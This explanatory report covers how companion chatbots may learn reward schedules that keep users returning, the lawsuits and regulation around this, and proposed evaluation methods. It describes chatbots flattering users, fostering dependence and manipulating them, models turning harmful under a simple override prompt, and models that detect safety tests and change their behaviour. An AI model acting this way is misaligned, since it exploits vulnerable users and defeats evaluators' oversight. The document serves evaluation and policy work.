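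The committee draws on Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote in a 2024 case about social media that technology may weaken the connection between an algorithm's decisions and people's right to free speech. Her example was a company that uses a language model to decide which posts to remove. But she wrote only for herself, and the court's main opinion generally treated platforms' choices about what to display as protected.

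There are good objections to drawing the line at machine learning. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, whom the committee also cites, point out that people can carefully shape a model's output to reflect their own views. Developers do this when they write a system prompt or train annotators to prefer a certain personality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection also concerned users, who may want to read a chatbot's output even if nobody wrote it. Law professor Cass Sunstein doubts that AI has speech rights of its own but accepts that restricting its output might violate people's rights.

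A company accused of building a compulsive chatbot could struggle to argue both that nobody intended the chatbot's behaviour and that the behaviour was the company's speech, because each argument weakens the other.

### Design for engagement in court

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after forming a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. When his family sued, the company argued that the constitution's free-speech protections covered the chatbot's replies. In May 2025 the judge rejected that defence at an early stage and let the family's product-liability claims proceed. Character.AI later announced that it would bar users under 18 and introduced other safeguards. The case has since settled, so the court never decided whether the chatbot's design was defective or had contributed to his death.

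Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through features such as memory, human-like empathy, flattery and a tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that Adam misused ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. After the family sued, the company announced controls that let parents link their accounts to their children's, turn off features such as memory and receive alerts if a child seems to be in acute distress.

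Claims like these could apply to a mechanic that a system learned in training, even if no law mentions rewards. A product can have a defective design even if its maker meant no harm, and the choice of training signal is arguably part of a chatbot's design. But the family must also show that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult when a chatbot has flattered someone, remembered his problems and given him dangerous information in the same conversations.

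### Feature, purpose, training signal or effect

Outside the United States, legislators have relied more on purpose and effect. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules barring companies from designing human-like AI services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce addiction. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive design more generally.

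| Target of the rule | Example | Does it reach a learned mechanic? | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature | The clause dropped from SB 243 | Yes | The chatbot gives rewards in the forbidden pattern |
| The designer's purpose | China's draft ban on making addiction a design goal | Usually not, unless the company knowingly keeps it | What people at the company wanted |
| The training signal | A ban on training chatbots to maximise return visits | Only if the banned signal produced it | What data and scores the company used |
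| The effect on users | The EU's ban on manipulation | Yes, if the effect is serious enough | The mechanic changed behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, harm |

A rule about purpose is the easiest for a company to satisfy honestly while its chatbot still does what the rule is meant to prevent. OpenAI's memo about raising daily active users by 5% would show that the company wanted more people to return, but not that anyone wanted ChatGPT to flatter them, let alone to ration its flattery. Such a rule becomes more useful once employees have noticed a mechanic, because their messages may then show why the company kept it.

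The privacy provisions of California's SB 1119 come close to regulating training signals. A company generally can't use personal information that a chatbot collects from a child except as needed to provide or maintain the service, keep people safe, or obey the law. This might prevent a company from training a reward model on children's reactions, but the company could argue that training is part of maintaining the service, or remove the details that identify each child. It could also train on adults' reactions and give children the resulting chatbot. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked for an explicit ban on training on children's conversations, but the enacted law doesn't contain one.

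A general ban on training for return visits would still let companies train on hearts, thumbs-up ratings or further messages, and select for retention through A/B tests. Banning all these signals would stop developers from learning which answers people find useful. In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general proposed a looser version, in which companies would separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about model safety. This could have given more weight to the objections of OpenAI employees who opposed the April update, but it would not restrict the signals companies use in training.

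Rules about effects most directly address the reason for regulating compulsive rewards, and they don't depend on how a mechanic arose. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn to manipulate people through training, even if its provider didn't intend it to. But it is hard to prove that a mechanic affected a particular person. Suppose a teasing goodbye raises the share of users who return the next day from 20% to 21% and drives nobody away. Of every 21 people who return, 20 would have done so anyway. On that evidence alone, there is less than a 5% chance that the goodbye brought back any particular returning user, while a civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not.

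A regulator could avoid this difficulty by using the company's A/B tests, if it could obtain them, to prove the average effect across all users. It would still have to show that the extra visits caused harm, and the studies of play time suggest that extra hours alone are poor evidence of harm.

A rule about a feature avoids both problems but can easily ban the wrong thing. The clause California dropped would have been better if it had covered only rewards that a chatbot varies for reasons unrelated to what the user has said or done. That would exempt the Spanish tutor and still cover a chatbot that gives affection at random, whether or not anyone intended it. It would also cover any chatbot whose warmth varies only because text generation is random, so legislators would have to decide how much randomness a company must remove.

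## How evaluators could detect a learned reward schedule

A law against randomly given affection is useful only if someone can detect the randomness. Existing tests mostly examine one reply or one short conversation, so they detect flattery and hooks much more easily than reward schedules, which exist only across many replies.

### What existing tests can see

Five benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) cover related behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) send a chatbot single messages. HumaneBench, by the group Building Humane Technology, uses 800 scenarios, such as teenagers' worries about body image, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), another language model plays a user who replies to the chatbot. ImpactBench also uses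 a simulated user, according to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*.

| Test | What the chatbot receives | Who scores the result | What each score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | One message | Three AI judges | One reply |
| INTIMA | One message | One AI judge | One reply |
| HumaneBench | One of 800 scenarios | Three AI judges | One scenario |
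| CogManip | A hidden goal, then messages from a simulated user | One AI judge | Four replies |
| ImpactBench | Messages from a simulated user with a hidden goal | One AI judge | One conversation |

In DarkBench's user retention category, a typical prompt comes from someone who has had a rough day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". The judges decide whether the reply tries to foster a sense of friendship. Across the 14 models tested, which are all now old, 77% of replies did, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The judges agreed with human raters on 81% to 88% of the replies in this category. However, because the user has asked for a friend, a kind answer can count against the chatbot. The test also doesn't measure whether users come back.

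INTIMA's 368 prompts are based on Reddit posts about AI companionship. Its retention label covers follow-up questions and other ways of continuing a conversation beyond what the user needs. Kaffee and colleagues found that all four tested models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Longer replies were more likely to show any of the traits, so a wordy chatbot may look clingier than a brief one.

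HumaneBench also tests whether instructions can make a chatbot behave worse. ForkLog reports that 67% of the 15 models turned harmful after a simple prompt to ignore people's interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most of the chatbots behaved safely by default, but *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) reports that nearly all of them failed to respect users' attention even without a harmful instruction.

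Two of the models that held up were also judges. All Global News' *AI Benchmark* lists GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judges. They took over after people had scored some replies by hand. The overlap doesn't prove favouritism, but Kran and colleagues found that a Gemini judge was more lenient than the other judges towards Gemini models' bias in favour of their own brand.

CogManip gave each of 13 models a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, so its results measure how a model pursues an assigned goal more than what it does by default. The judge rated each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum score of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, while GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower despite similar general ability.

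One tactic, called dependency, includes deliberately drawing out the conversation. When Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 extra instructions to pursue aims such as prolonging the dialogue or making the user more dependent, its dependency score rose by 0.70. Instructions to respect the user's autonomy lowered the score by 1.41. An evaluator should therefore read a chatbot's system prompt before attributing this behavior to its training.

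Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users gave up their own judgment more often when chatbots manipulated them more. But the simulated users had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when a chatbot targeted their weaknesses, so this result partly reflects those instructions. Four replies are too few to reveal most schedules. If a chatbot rewards one reply in ten at random, 66% of four-reply conversations will contain no reward.

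ImpactBench tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, and in emotional conversations they avoided asking for continued engagement only 1.7% of the time. However, the judge gives one verdict per conversation, so a chatbot that asks once fails in the same way as one that asks in every reply. Experts also rated 71% of sampled conversations as putting significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot, and MIT Media Lab warns that the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

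A gentler method would be better for finding habits. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an AI auditor that continues a realistic conversation. In one version, the auditor has instructions to observe passively, so that the other model acts without outside pressure. The paper covers agents that do more than they should, but an auditor could observe a companion chatbot the same way.

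### A proposed test for reward schedules

No published study seems to have tested a chatbot for a learned reward schedule. In the closest precedent, *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a chatbot was to give each type of reply when the user was in a particular state. They sorted users' messages into five types, such as inner distress and requests for help, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, emotional validation and follow-up questions. They used about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika.

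This approach can reveal changes that no single reply would show. Over four weeks, the estimated chance that GPT-4.1 would respond to a user's inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. The mix of users' messages didn't detectably change, so it doesn't explain the decline.

Chu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain observed behaviour. Its predictions were about as accurate overall as those from simple counts, but more accurate for rare types of message. An evaluator who can generate thousands of conversations could probably use simple counts instead.

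A test for reward schedules could replace the categories of distress with signs that the user may leave. The evaluator would create simulated users with different personalities and have each talk to the chatbot every day for a month, with the chatbot's memory turned on. A judge would then label every reply separately for praise, affection, personal disclosures by the chatbot and promises of a surprise, because a chatbot might show affection only occasionally while praising everything.

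At chosen points, the evaluator would copy the conversation and continue it in two ways. In one copy, the user says, "I'm getting bored with these chats." In the other, she says, "I'm getting bored with my job." Since the user is bored in both copies and the conversations are otherwise identical, a chatbot that is consistently more affectionate in the first must be responding to the threat of leaving, or at least to the complaint about the chats.

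A plain goodbye would be a worse test because many polite people become warmer when they say goodnight, and a chatbot may have learned the habit from ordinary writing. A chatbot's response to a complaint about the chats is also hard to interpret, since a good chatbot should try to be more interesting. The evaluator should therefore also test less explicit signs that a user is losing interest, such as shorter messages and longer gaps between visits.

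Suppose the chatbot gives affection in 20% of replies to the neutral message and 30% of replies to the sign of leaving. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the evaluator needs this many replies in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference, to 25% against 20%, raises the number needed to about 1,090 replies per group.

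The formula assumes that the replies are independent, but replies from the same conversation resemble each other. If the evaluator takes ten replies from each conversation and the correlation between them is 0.1, the evaluator needs 1.9 times as many replies, or about 550 per group. Taking one reply from each of 290 conversations is more efficient.

Mistakes by the judge also make the difference harder to detect. If the judge catches 80% of affectionate replies and wrongly labels 10% of the others as affectionate, true rates of 30% and 20% will be measured as 31% and 24%. The evaluator would then need about 635 replies per group.

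This comparison would catch a chatbot that behaves like EA's matchmaker and gives a reward when someone is about to quit. It would miss a pure random-ratio schedule, in which the chance of a reward is the same whatever the user does. To look for other schedules, the evaluator could compare two copies of a conversation, one in which the chatbot's last five replies contain compliments and one in which they don't. If the chatbot is more likely to give a compliment next in the second copy, it is spacing them out.

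There is some evidence that a chatbot's replies depend on recent history as well as the user's latest message. Chu and colleagues could predict the type of a chatbot's next reply better when they also knew the type of its previous one. This could be only because conversations tend to stay on one subject, so an experiment with copied conversations would be more informative than transcripts.

### Learned variation and sampling noise

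If a chatbot praises some answers and ignores others, the cause may be the ordinary randomness of text generation. An evaluator can measure this randomness by giving the chatbot the same conversation 100 times. If 70 of the replies praise the user, the chance of praise at that point is about 70%, with a margin of error of nine percentage points. The user's messages were the same each time, so they can't explain why the other 30 replies contain no praise.

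This also solves the problem of the Spanish tutor that praises only correct sentences. The tutor is giving honest feedback if it praises the same correct sentence every time, but if it praises that sentence only 70% of the time, it is adding some randomness of its own.

But repeated prompts can't show where the 70% came from. Training may have moved the chance of praise to a rate that brings people back, or the rate may be incidental, and the finished chatbot can look identical in either case.

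To tell them apart, the evaluator has to run the same conversations on checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. Suppose that, before engagement training, the chatbot gives affection in 20% of replies whether or not the user seems about to leave. After training, the rate is still 20% for the neutral message but rises to 30% when the user seems about to leave. This would be good evidence that something in the training taught the chatbot to react to signs of leaving. Detecting this change takes about 540 replies in each of four groups, or nearly 2,200 in total, compared with 580 for testing the finished chatbot alone.

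Even if training produced the schedule, the engagement signal may not be the cause, because developers often change several things at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Evaluators could better isolate the signal by comparing the model with a control that goes through the same training without it, like Han and colleagues' version with no weight on hearts. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so evaluators would want several runs of each. This would be expensive for a large model, but developers could do it with a smaller one.

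When a company selects model versions by A/B test, no single training step separates "before" from "after", so the evaluator could run the conversations on both the released and rejected versions. If the released versions are consistently more affectionate towards users who seem about to leave, the company may have selected for this behaviour without training on it.

### Reward models, company records and human trials

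An evaluator could test more directly what training encourages by using a company's reward model. The evaluator could take 500 ordinary replies and write two new endings for each, one with a hook, such as a promise to reveal a common mistake, and one that gives the same information outright. The two endings should be equally long so that length doesn't affect the scores. If the hooks score higher on average, training will tend to make them more common.

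The evaluator should also measure the size of the gap, since even a small advantage in score can make a rare hook several times as common. If the company combines several reward models, the evaluator should use the combined score, because a helpfulness model may cancel out the advantage.

To look for a schedule, the evaluator could use the reward model to score the same compliment after conversations with different amounts of recent praise. A reward model that scores the compliment higher after a long gap would encourage spacing out praise. But a reward model that takes only the end of a conversation as input, as Chai's later ones did, couldn't encourage spacing from one day to the next.

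Company records can rule out some explanations. For example, if every training label depended on the user's next message, training can't have directly taught the chatbot to space rewards over several days. Records can also show which A/B test results led to a release, and whether employees noticed a mechanic and kept it. They are less useful for proving that a mechanic exists, because employees don't document a mechanic they haven't noticed.

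Code is the best evidence of mechanics that developers built in. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines twelve repositories of code for AI companions and similar agents. One companion, Psycheros, can start a conversation on a schedule or after a period of inactivity, and a cooldown limits how often it does so. An engineer wrote that trigger, though a user who heard from Psycheros after three quiet days might think the model had learned to miss her. An optional component chooses between silence, a "murmur" on a timeline and a proposal to wake the main model, so a single message can result from both code and a model.

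Comparing a system's records with what users saw helps evaluators detect a learned schedule. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a month-long trial of Lita, a companion on the workplace app Slack. The trial combined an audit of the software, complete logs of its behaviour and a questionnaire. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the underlying model, so anything Lita did to bring people back wasn't learned through training on their reactions. An evaluator with the same three sources for a commercial companion could trace a message from the user's screen back to the rule or model that produced it.

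Only a trial with people can show whether a reward schedule works on them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a longitudinal study in which people used a plain companion built on GPT-4.1. The researchers compared participants' ratings of it with those of their own AI companions to see how far results from a research chatbot apply to commercial chatbots.

To test for a reward schedule, evaluators mainly need to compare two chatbots that give equal amounts of praise at different times. One would follow the trained model's timing. Each person using the other would receive as many compliments as a partner in the first group, but at moments unrelated to their own behaviour. Psychologists call this a yoked control. Evaluators would need to rewrite the compliments to fit each conversation, so that the chatbot doesn't, for example, say "great work!" in response to bad news.

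The researchers could ask about wanting and liking every week, as Kirk and colleagues did, then stop everyone's access for a week and see who returned without being paid. A few weeks later, they could ask whether people regretted the time they spent. Returning more often would be a bad sign if people also enjoyed it less and regretted it more, but not by itself. The trial would need about 1,090 people in each group to detect a rise in returns from 20% to 25%, slightly more in total than Kirk and colleagues had for all five of their chatbots.

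These methods require very different levels of cooperation from the company:

| Method | Access it requires |
|---|---|
| Copied conversations and repeated prompts | An account or a developer interface, with a way to restart from the same point |
| Checkpoint comparison | Models from before and after engagement training, and ideally a control model |
| Reward-model scoring | A way to submit replies and get scores back |
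| Records review | Code, system prompts, training objectives, A/B test results and internal messages |
| Human trial | Volunteers, and control over which version each one uses |

The company could let evaluators score conversations with its reward model without handing over the model, so this may be the easiest form of inside access to negotiate. Outsiders who test a consumer app need a separate account for each copy of a conversation, because the app's memory could carry information from one copy to another. They may also need a full month to test a month's worth of visits.

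### What can defeat the tests

A language model playing a user doesn't form habits, and Yue and colleagues accept that simulated users may lack real people's irrationality and resistance. Simulated users therefore can't provide evidence that a reward schedule works. This limitation matters less in the test with copied conversations, where the simulated user only has to write a convincing message and the evaluator measures the chatbot's reaction. But if real users show that they are losing interest in ways no simulated user does, the test will miss whatever the chatbot learned to do in response to those signs.

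Judges may disagree about what counts as a reward. When ImpactBench's AI judge scored the same conversations three times, all three verdicts matched in 82.5% of cases. The majority view of outside experts matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, but the experts often disagreed with each other, and on some measures their agreement was barely above chance. CogManip's judge had a correlation of only 0.46 with human raters, even after the researchers adjusted for raters' different scoring habits.

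Using more AI judges can make labels more consistent without making them more accurate. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA's labels with three AI judges instead of one, and all three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. But three similar models may make the same mistakes. Chu and colleagues' AI judge identified only about a third of the replies that people had labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral to outside help.

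Some disagreements are about values. INTIMA can count a follow-up question as a retention strategy, while Chu and colleagues worry when a chatbot stops asking distressed people follow-up questions. Both can be right, because a question can help someone think or merely keep them talking. The evaluator should therefore label narrow behaviours, such as "asks a question" or "says it missed the user", and have people similar to the intended users separately rate how rewarding each behaviour is.

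Those people shouldn't also have to identify the manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply contained a dark pattern. Participants readily noticed patterns such as invasions of privacy, but often took flattery, politeness and long answers for normal help. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient. A schedule would presumably be even harder to notice.

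Personalisation can hide a schedule from tests that simulate average users. Suppose a chatbot has learned to target 2% of its users, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulations, and that 50% of its replies to them are affectionate when they show signs of leaving, compared with 20% otherwise. Across all users, signs of leaving would raise the rate only from 20% to 20.6%, and an evaluator would need about 70,000 replies with those signs and as many without to detect the difference. If the evaluator knew which users to simulate, about 36 of each would be enough.

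It is hard to know which users to simulate, and testing many types produces false alarms. Chu and colleagues made 518 comparisons between groups of users, which at the usual 5% threshold would yield about 26 positive results by chance even if no real differences existed. Only five differences survived their strictest correction. An evaluator could search one set of conversations for groups with suspicious results, then test only those groups in a fresh set. Real usage logs would help with the search because they include kinds of people the evaluator hasn't thought of.

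Models can also detect tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a model that detects a test may give evaluators the answers they want and behave differently with ordinary users. A model might easily detect a simulated user who threatens to leave at the same point in every conversation.

Comparisons between checkpoints are especially vulnerable if the later model is better at recognising tests, because it may hide the behaviour that training gave it, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Continuing real conversations, with users' permission, would make the test harder to recognise. The evaluator could also check whether praise and affection are as frequent in the test as in ordinary use. A large gap would be a reason to distrust a reassuring result. The UK AI Security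 Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, so reading the model's written reasoning may help less.

### Separating built, incidental and learned mechanics

The most useful combination is to review the code and system prompt for timers, reward counters and instructions to keep people talking, then compare checkpoints using copied conversations and repeated prompts. If the reward pattern disappears when the evaluator runs the model without these features, someone probably built at least part of it.

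If the pattern remains, the evaluator should look for it in the model as it was before engagement training. A learned pattern will be absent or weaker there, and it should also be weaker in a control model trained without the engagement signal. The evaluator can then use reward-model scores to confirm that training favoured it. An incidental pattern will already be present before engagement training, and the evaluator can repeat prompts to confirm that it comes from randomness.

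Some patterns won't fit any of the three origins. For example, a vampire character may always beg the user to stay, even before engagement training and without any randomness, because the model is imitating novels.

Instructions and training can also work together, which may be what happened with ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026. The evaluator can test for this by running the old and new models both with and without the app's system prompt. Suppose these were the shares of replies that ended in a teaser:

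| Model | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before engagement training | 1% | 3% |
| After engagement training | 2% | 30% |

The system prompt would be triggering a habit that the new model had learned in training. Evaluators would blame only the prompt if they tested just the new model, or only the training if they compared the models just with the prompt in place. The company could stop the teasers by editing the prompt, but a later edit might bring them back.

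A regulator applying a rule about effects would also need the human trial, because only that method can show whether a mechanic changes what people do. Outsiders with only a user account can still show that a chatbot becomes more affectionate when people seem about to leave. Such evidence supports claims about how a system responds but not why, a limit that Chu and colleagues note in their own estimates.
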